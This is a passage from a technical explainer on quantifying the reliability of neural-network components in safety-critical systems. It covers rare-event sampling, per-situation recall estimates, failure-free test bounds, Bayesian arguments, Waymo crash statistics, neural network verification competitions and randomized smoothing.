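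Misclassifications within a cell may be rare, so most random samples would miss them. The researchers instead use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method finds the tenth of the samples that come closest to being misclassified, generates new samples at least that close, and repeats. An event with a probability of one in a million takes about six stages. With 1,000 samples per stage, that is about 6,000 samples, compared with millions for simple random sampling.

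Even so, testing one CIFAR-10 cell takes 6.74 seconds, and testing 10,000 would take almost 19 hours. So the researchers test only a random sample of the cells and compute a weighted average of their misclassification rates. The workshop version tested the most heavily weighted cells instead. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* gave estimates of 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.234 for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of about 0.024 and 0.085.

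Here the estimates are higher than the test errors, whereas they were lower for the artificial datasets. One reason is the fifth assumption, that every image in a cell is equally likely. Most images in an MNIST cell look like a digit covered in strong random noise, which a scanner would rarely produce. The estimate is therefore closer to the failure rate on noisy copies of typical images than to the failure rate in ordinary use.

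The newer sampling scheme also appears to count the operational profile twice. The cells come from collected images, so if those images follow the profile, common kinds of image already have more cells than rare kinds. Weighting each cell by its density then favors the common kinds again. Suppose 90 of 100 images are of a common kind with a 1% failure rate, and 10 are of a rare kind with a 10% failure rate. The correct overall rate is 1.9%, but if each common image also gets nine times the weight of a rare one, the weighted average is only 1.1%.

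This may help explain why the MNIST estimates were far below the plain average over cells, although the researchers attribute the difference to an uneven profile. The estimates for CIFAR-10, which has a flatter profile, were closer to the plain average. The researchers also applied the method to networks trained to resist small alterations and to an object detector on a simulated underwater vehicle. In the vehicle study, a fault tree linked the detector's errors to hazards for the whole vehicle.

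### A separate estimate for each situation

People can't interpret a cell in pixel space, so an engineer can't use the results to decide when a vehicle should stay parked. Herd and colleagues instead divide the conditions of use into situations that people can recognize. Combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations.

CUBICS keeps two counts for each situation, one of successes and one of failures. If a detector has found r people and missed s, the estimated chance that it finds the next one is

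(r + aW) / (r + s + W)

where a is the chance assumed before any data and W, usually 2, is how many observations that assumption is worth. With a at 0.5, this amounts to starting each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The uncertainty is W/(r + s + W), as in the earlier comparison of 8 images with 998. An overall estimate then combines the situations according to how often each is likely to occur, using the rules of subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that carry an explicit amount of uncertainty.

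The counts can keep growing after the component enters service. The researchers suggest running a new component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but doesn't control the vehicle. This works only if a person or a better sensor identifies the component's mistakes, because a detector that misses a pedestrian doesn't record the miss.

The vehicle's situation may also be uncertain. CUBICS then splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of clear weather is 0.8 and that of fog is 0.2, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog.

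This rule doesn't use the failure as evidence about the weather. Suppose the component fails 1% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. When the probability of clear weather is 0.8 and the probability of fog is 0.2, about 93% of failures happen in fog, but the rule attributes only 20% of them to fog. If every observation had these probabilities, the estimated failure rate would approach 10.8% for both clear weather and fog.

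Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on a simulated component with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged to the true rates, with wider distributions for rare situations. The simulation met the method's assumptions by design, and the true situation was always known, so the test confirmed the arithmetic but did not check the splitting rule.

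### The pedestrian detector

The second test used a real network. The researchers trained a recent version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labeled driving images. They ran it on the 10,000 validation images and sorted the results by weather and time of day. Each labeled person counted as one trial, and the researchers measured recall, the share of those people that the detector found.

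| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 describes clear days well, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people. With so few observations, the recall there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44. Even the top of that range is far below the recall on clear days, so if the 22 trials are independent, they are enough to conclude that the detector does worse in these conditions. Herd and colleagues list this situation as one where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high, which doesn't fit their numbers.

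Separate estimates for each situation also let a manufacturer account for uncertainty when checking a requirement. Suppose the manufacturer requires a recall of at least 0.6 in every situation. The detector almost certainly meets this on clear days and almost certainly doesn't in fog at dawn or dusk. On rainy nights, the probability that it does is about 23%, based on the counts. The pooled figure would meet the requirement. CUBICS builds on work that uses subjective logic to model how pieces of evidence depend on each other, including *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024).

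The starting assumption has some influence where data are scarce. Changing the assumed recall from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for foggy dawns and dusks from 0.217 to 0.283, but barely affects the one for clear days. For foggy nights, the validation images contained only one truck, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is 0%, while CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. That 0.33 comes mostly from the assumed recall of 0.5, so an engineer should take it as a sign that more data are needed.

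Wrong weather labels can cause larger errors. The researchers moved some of the clear-day evidence into other situations to imitate an unreliable weather label. Moving 1% of it, or about 42 people, into fog at dawn or dusk would double the estimated recall there, from 0.25 to about 0.51. The researchers report that uncertainty rises as more evidence is mislabeled, and conclude that the result is not overconfident. But by their formula, the uncertainty for the foggy situation would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the formula counts the mislabeled observations as real observations in fog.

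### What the larger uncertainty means

When CUBICS combines the situations into one overall recall for the detector, the recall is again 0.653, but its uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.000081. A simple estimate based on about 1,150 people would have the same uncertainty, whereas the pooled estimate uses 24,650. The 95% margin widens from about ±0.6 percentage points to about ±2.8. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 15 to 25.

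Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled figure may be overconfident, because it doesn't reflect the limited evidence from rare situations or the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. This is true if the vehicle will operate in a different mix of conditions from the one in the validation images. If the mix is the same and the trials are independent, the pooled margin is correct, because each random trial has the same overall chance of success even when success rates differ between situations. Ordinary statistics for a proportion then apply.

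Much of the factor of 21 may reflect how many situations the researchers defined rather than a property of the detector. Suppose 1,000 observations divide evenly among ten situations. The uncertainty is about 0.020 (2/102) in each situation and about 0.002 (2/1,002) for the pooled data. Averaging the ten situations gives a figure about ten times as large as pooling, even if the component performs identically in all of them. The pedestrian study sorted its images into five kinds of weather and at least three times of day, which would make 15 or more situations. The rules of subjective logic are more complicated than an average, but a factor of about 21 is unsurprising with that many situations.

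Defining more situations also leaves less data for each. Ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 situations, which would leave an average of 24 of the 24,650 people in each, about as many as there were in fog at dawn or dusk. To address this, the researchers suggest organizing situations in a hierarchy, so that estimates for rare situations can also use evidence from similar ones.

### Are people in the same image independent trials?

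All the margins above assume that each person is an independent trial. The validation set averages about 2.5 labeled people per image, and some images have none, so many people share an image and any fog, glare or motion blur in it. If the detector misses one person in a dark, blurred image, it is more likely to miss another.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent trials. If n people appear in groups of m, and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is ρ, the effective number is

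n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.5. If the 22 people in fog appeared in 11 images with two people each, they would count as about 15 independent trials. If they appeared in two images with 11 people each, they would count as fewer than 4, and the conclusion that the detector does worse in fog would be based on little more than two images.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that misses may cluster under conditions more specific than the situations they define, such as dark clothing at night. They also note that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more dangerous than missing a distant, mostly hidden one, although each counts as one failure. They do not discuss people who appear in the same image.

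One remedy is to treat each image as one trial and count a failure if the detector misses anyone who matters. The resulting rate is per image, so it can't be compared with a recall per person. Another remedy is to keep counting people but estimate the margin by resampling whole images, which preserves the clusters.

The problem would be worse in service, because a video camera records the same person many times. At 30 frames a second, someone in view for ten seconds would produce 300 nearly identical trials, which the uncertainty formula would treat as independent. The calculated uncertainty for a fleet could therefore be very small even if its cameras had recorded only a few people in fog.

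### Where the weights come from

Software engineers have long weighted failure rates by expected use. Herd and colleagues cite J. D. Musa on operational profiles, and later Bayesian studies that treat the profile as uncertain and liable to change over time. For a learned component, the profile is often the least certain part of the calculation because it describes where the component is used rather than the component itself.

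In the pedestrian test, the weights came from the validation images. Fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 22 of the 24,650 people, or 0.09%, so it had almost no effect on the overall recall. In a coastal town where 5% of the people a car meets are in such fog, the same detector's overall recall would be about 0.633 instead of 0.653. Even with correct weights, an average can hide a dangerous situation, which is a reason to set requirements for each situation as well as overall.

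The weights also need the same unit as the failure rates. Recall is a rate per person, so the weight for rainy nights should be the share, of all the people the car meets, that it meets on rainy nights. A weather service can supply the share of hours that are dark and rainy, but that may be a very different number because fewer people are outside then.

An engineer who doesn't know the exact shares can still bound the overall failure rate by using limits on them. The overall rate is a weighted average, so it is highest when the situations with the highest failure rates have the largest shares the limits allow. For the centerline network in the earlier example, if fog never exceeds 20% of the profile, the overall rate can't exceed about 21 in 10,000. If nothing is known about the weather, the only safe figure is the rate in fog, 1 in 100.

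Simulation can also generate a profile. Dong and colleagues had their underwater vehicle follow planned routes past six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. Random disturbances made the images differ between missions. The frequencies in such a dataset come from the simulator and may differ from those at sea.

None of these approaches assigns a weight to a condition that nobody thought of. CUBICS assumes that its list of situations is complete. It also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays fixed, so it weights old and new observations equally.

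The weights matter even more when comparing two components. Suppose detector A has a recall of 0.70 in clear weather and 0.30 in fog, and detector B has 0.65 and 0.25. A is better in both conditions. But if A's developer ran half of its trials in fog and B's developer ran only 5%, the pooled recalls are 0.50 for A and 0.63 for B, so B appears better. Applying the same weights to both corrects the ranking. With 5% fog, A's overall recall is 0.68, compared with 0.63 for B.

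This correction is possible only if both developers publish their results by situation and define the situations the same way. Testing both detectors on the same labeled images is simpler, but it doesn't fix a shortage of data. If one detector finds 5 of 22 people in fog and another finds 9, the difference could easily be due to chance.

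## How much testing would demonstrate a very low failure rate?

A few dozen trials can expose a component that fails often. Showing that a component almost never fails takes far more trials, because a good component and a mediocre one can both pass a short test.

### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer makes the test long enough that a component with rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

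(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials. Showing that it is below one in a billion per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, takes 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years.

The 95% confidence level means that a component whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular component meets the limit, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. Even a component whose true rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials, and so not passing.

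A test record that includes failures can still support a low bound on the failure rate. With k failures in n trials, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. This is about 3.0/n for no failures, 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. A component with no failures in 3,000 trials has a bound of 0.001, while one with a single failure in 100,000 trials has a bound of about 0.00005. The first component may be better, but a buyer who chose it because it had no failures would be accepting a bound about 20 times higher.

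The calculation applies only if the component stays the same. If its developers repair it after a failure, they have a new component, and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that no practical test can demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Both were about conventional software, but most of their reasoning depends only on inputs and failures, so it applies equally to neural networks.

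*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) assumes that software fails at random because its inputs arrive at random, even though the program doesn't wear out. A program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p will fail within t hours with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). The paper's requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A unit that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

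They then consider three shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging, since a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. But the bugs that remain are those that rarely cause failures. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

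Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives few inputs. If it receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 32 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Modern data centers can run a network on images much faster than a camera supplies them, but the 3/p rule would require about 10¹⁵ independent images, each with a correct label.

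The remaining shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three versions of a program vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one joint failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of a joint failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. If shared failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

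There is also reason to expect shared failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. For example, two centerline networks might each fail on 1 image in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, with fog in 5% of images. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives about 0.35 joint failures per million images. Even if the networks fail independently within each kind of weather, the correct figure is about 5 per million, 14 times as high, because fog affects both.

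Littlewood and Strigini's main argument is Bayesian. They treat the failure rate λ as uncertain and ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If all rates start with equal weight, the weight on λ after the test is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

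After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should expect a 50% chance that the system will run another 1,000 hours without failure, a 95% chance that it will run another 53, and only a 0.1% chance that it will run another million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is rather unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with real prior knowledge. They ask what this observer must have believed before a 1,000-hour test to give even odds, after it, of surviving a million hours. In their example, the observer already put the chance at 46%, and the test added only four percentage points.

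The two papers don't rule out numerical claims at higher failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance for nuclear plants under which safety-critical software can never be claimed to have a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. Demonstrating that probability takes about 30,000 failure-free demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

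### What prior knowledge can add

The Bayesian argument makes an exception for anyone who has good reason to expect a low failure rate before testing starts. A development method's record of success can be one such reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has met its target in all n previous projects, an observer with no other knowledge should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next project meeting its target. Ten successes in ten projects give 92%, which is encouraging but far from a one-in-a-billion guarantee. The calculation also requires that the new product resemble the old ones and that somebody has established that the old ones met the target.

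Another possibility, described in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, is to pair a complex component with a much simpler one. Suppose a learned component fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and a simple conventional backup has a 99% chance of containing no faults. The system fails only if the learned component fails and the backup is faulty, so its probability of failure on a demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Unlike with two fallible versions, hard inputs don't undermine this multiplication, because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. However, the 99% is hard to justify. By the formula for development methods, it would take 98 similar backups that had all proved faultless.

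Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer assumptions than a full Bayesian calculation. The full calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and the result depends heavily on those probabilities when a test produces few or no failures. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a limited prior belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

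To show that the rate is below a limit b when no failures have occurred, the worst prior can be found by hand. It puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above b. After n failure-free trials, the confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table shows how much testing would bring this to 95% if ε is a tenth of the limit.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most ε | Trials for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Years for a limit of one in a billion per hour |
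|---|---|---|
| None (the 3/p rule) | 30,000 | 342,000 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 373,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 95,000 |
| 94% | 2,100 | 24,000 |

Strong prior evidence meaningfully reduces the testing needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but demonstrating one in a billion remains impractical. The prior claim must concern a rate ε that is stricter than the limit b. If the two are equal, the formula gives θ however long the test lasts.

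Early versions of the method dealt with systems such as nuclear protection software, where testers expected no failures. AI systems fail in operation, so Strigini, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that contain failures, first in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and then in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the approach could make the required amount of road testing feasible if confidence in a vehicle is already fairly high.

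Once failures occur, the assessor also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, and the result can depend strongly on it. For the component with one failure in 100,000 trials, let the maximum acceptable rate be 1 in 10,000 and the prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 be 90%. If the assessor assumes the rate can't be below 1 in 10 million, the worst-case confidence that the component meets the maximum is 99.5%. If rates down to 1 in 10 billion are allowed, it drops to 17%, because the worst prior then puts its 90% on a nearly perfect component, which would almost never have produced the observed failure. For a car, the chance of a mechanical breakdown can supply a lower limit, but a neural network considered alone has no such obvious limit.

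Developers can also put a component into service in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation on a small scale justifies a prediction about the next limited period. Each safe period supports a somewhat stronger prediction. Staging limits the early risk but does not remove it, because the public is exposed to the component before anyone has demonstrated the final failure rate.

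### Simulating rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate for the excess. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in a million, and a car's software fails in 10% of those cases. These failures occur on one trip in 10 million, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce ten of them.

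If half of the simulated trips include a running child, 200 trips are enough to produce about ten failures. This makes the situation 500,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 0.000002 of a failure. Ten of them in 200 trips give an estimated failure rate of 0.00002/200, which is again 1 in 10 million.

The reduction in testing comes from assuming that the engineer knows how often children run into the road. If it actually happens on one trip in 100,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The simulator must also make the software fail as often as it would on a real road, which is hard to achieve for a camera network that may react to details of texture and light.

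The estimate also rests on a less obvious assumption, that the engineer has chosen the right situations. Suppose the software also fails on 1 ordinary trip in 10,000, for an unknown reason. That is 1,000 times the estimated rate, yet there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 ordinary trips in the simulation would reveal it. Importance sampling can measure the probability of a known danger very efficiently, but it is poor at showing that there are no other dangers.

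Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues used to find misclassified images within a cell, needs a score that shows how close each simulated case is to failure. The engineer doesn't have to name the dangerous situations. If failures occur without near misses, the score can't guide the search toward them.

### How many trials are in a video?

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes. If each frame were an independent trial, 17 minutes without an error would demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 frames. But consecutive frames are nearly identical (for example, when a pedestrian stays in view for ten seconds), so each new frame adds little evidence.

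Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, represent this dependence with two unknowns. X is the probability that a run of the software fails, and Λ is the probability that the next run fails if the last one did. When Λ is high, failures come in long clusters separated by long successful stretches, and a short test can easily fall between two clusters. For small X, a cluster begins on any given frame with a probability of about X(1 − Λ), so the failure-free bound requires about

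n = 3 / [X(1 − Λ)]

If Λ is 0.99, the average cluster lasts 100 frames. Showing that X is below 1 in 10,000 then takes 3 million frames, or about 28 hours of video. Engineers have to assume a value for Λ or take it from other evidence, because a test without failures contains no information about what happens after one. The model also covers only dependence between neighboring runs, and 28 hours of video in clear weather would not show how often the component fails in fog.

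A complete decision or encounter is often a better choice of trial. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a car may carry out a planned maneuver. They count each decision as one trial, however many sensor readings went into it, and warn that even successive decisions are only approximately independent.

Their example also shows how hard it can be to identify failures. If the monitor allows a maneuver and a collision follows, the monitor was wrong. If it makes the car brake and no collision follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation, so the failure count depends partly on a model.

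The bound also depends on which kinds of failure are counted. In Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor gives two false alarms and misses two dangers. The 95% bound is about 1.8 in 10,000 for all errors and 1.3 in 10,000 for missed dangers. The second figure could not be calculated from a log that recorded only "four failures". Treating all four as missed dangers is not necessarily cautious, because Salako and Muhammad show that attempts to use such coarse data conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

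### The record of driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the failure-free bound to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only 3.9 million miles.

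Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes more driving. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, a figure DARPA later cited. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because RAND's assumptions imply about 99 deaths over that distance. It also doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula.

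The objection matters if driverless cars are much safer. For a death rate 80% lower, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. RAND's formula gives 177 million, which can't be enough, because even a test without any deaths would need to cover 275 million.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles if the crashes are independent. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent than for human drivers. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway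 Safety, which also found a large reduction, using a different measure of crashes over about 50 million miles.

Waymo has therefore driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's best-known estimate, but that estimate applies only if there were no deaths over that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

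RAND's figure also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas and leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the restriction to mapped urban roads a limitation of the data. Within the five areas, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so the overall reduction of 82% depends on where the cars drove.

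The record also combines many software and hardware releases. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and because it wants to measure how the service as a whole has affected safety. But a pooled rate can hide a bad release. If one release drove a tenth of the miles with 2.2 injury crashes per million and the rest averaged 0.5, the pooled rate would still be 0.67. A new release also has little evidence of its own. After 20 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate in RAND's report. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

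A crash rate also doesn't measure how often any one component fails. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault resulted from a detached wheel, not from the driving software. A perception network can also fail without causing a crash. It can miss a pedestrian in one frame but find the person in the next, another sensor can find the person, or the car may have been going to stop anyway. To estimate the network's failure rate, an engineer would need labeled records of its outputs, divided into encounters far enough apart to count as separate trials.

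## What do proofs and statistical certificates about a neural network guarantee?

Testing gives evidence only about inputs similar to those tested. A proof can cover every input in a region at once, so it might avoid the need for tests that last thousands of years. Engineers call any guarantee that holds under stated conditions a certificate, whether it rests on a proof or on statistics. The four methods in common use guarantee quite different things.

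| Method | What it guarantees | For which inputs | With what probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The output meets a stated requirement | Every input in a chosen region | Certainty, if the verifier is correct |
| Randomized smoothing | The predicted class stays the same | Every input within a calculated distance of one image | A chosen confidence for each image, such as 99.9% |
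| Conformal prediction | A margin around the output contains the true value | The next input, on average | A chosen rate, such as 99% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | The average error rate is below a limit | Inputs from the same source as the training data | A chosen confidence, such as 95% |

### How a verifier covers a whole region

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement, and tries to prove that the network's output meets the requirement for every input in the set. For the centerline network, the set might be every image in which each color value is within 2 steps of its value in a given photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255. The requirement might be that the estimate stays within 2 meters of the true distance. Each image has 216,000 color values with five options for each, so the number of such images has about 151,000 digits, which is too many to test one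 by one.

A verifier can compute bounds on what each layer can produce. In many networks, each node is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network with an input x between −1 and 1, two nodes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output y = a + b. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. That bound is valid but loose, because a and b are never both positive and so y never exceeds 1.

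The network meets a requirement that y stay below 1.5, but the bound of 2 is too loose to prove this. The verifier can then split the problem by the sign of x. When x is negative, a is zero, and when x is positive, b is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the requirement.

An incomplete method only computes bounds. If the bounds don't prove the requirement, the network may violate it, or the bounds may be too loose. A complete method keeps splitting the problem until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the requirement. Both kinds usually replace intervals with shapes that also record how nodes vary together. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on one such shape, states the principle behind all of them: if the shape encloses every possible output and satisfies the requirement, the network satisfies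 it too.

Splitting is slow because each ReLU doubles the number of possible cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program did well in practice because it could skip most of the splits. Often, after it split on about 10% of the nodes, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

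### From collision avoidance to image networks

Katz and colleagues tried their program on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and outputs one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". The researchers proved, for example, that one network always outputs "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. That proof took more than five hours. They also found a counterexample to another property. It confirmed a flaw seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the affected network.

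These networks are now an easy test. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. An intentionally simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and computed bounds but never split the problem into smaller cases, proved only 54 of the 139. In the other 85 cases, the network met the requirement, but the entry's bounds were too loose to prove it.

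The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94% of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the networks.

| Task | Architecture | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
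| Traffic signs | Convolutional, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Residual convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generated road images | Convolutional and transformer | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network, but some of those checks let only a single pixel vary. The networks for generated road images have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but 77 checks on them remained undecided. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which proposes a tighter method, attributes the difficulty to self-attention, because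 it multiplies varying quantities together. The selection of checks also affects these scores. The transformer benchmark's designers removed images that were easy to prove and those with known counterexamples.

A common summary is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust, meaning that no change up to a given size alters the answer. One network in the competition report classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly. For changes of up to 2 steps in each color value, the winning verifier proved 66.0% of the images robust and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, which complicates comparisons between architectures. It is not a failure probability, although Dong and colleagues used robustness as one input to such a probability.

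### How certain is a proof?

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In a competition between such programs, the organizers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Some errors would go unnoticed. One tool reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, whereas the winner could prove only 123. The first tool may be right, but the set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The same tool also received penalties on ten other checks. Another entry, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet they earn the same points as proofs. Ladner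 and colleagues would like to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not refute another tool's proof. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 properties, the winner proved 34 and found counterexamples to the other 16, but two other tools found counterexamples to 17, so at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample. Nobody received a penalty, probably because of this rule.

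### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn an existing classifier into a new one. They add random noise to many copies of an image, run the original network on each copy and take the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

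R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

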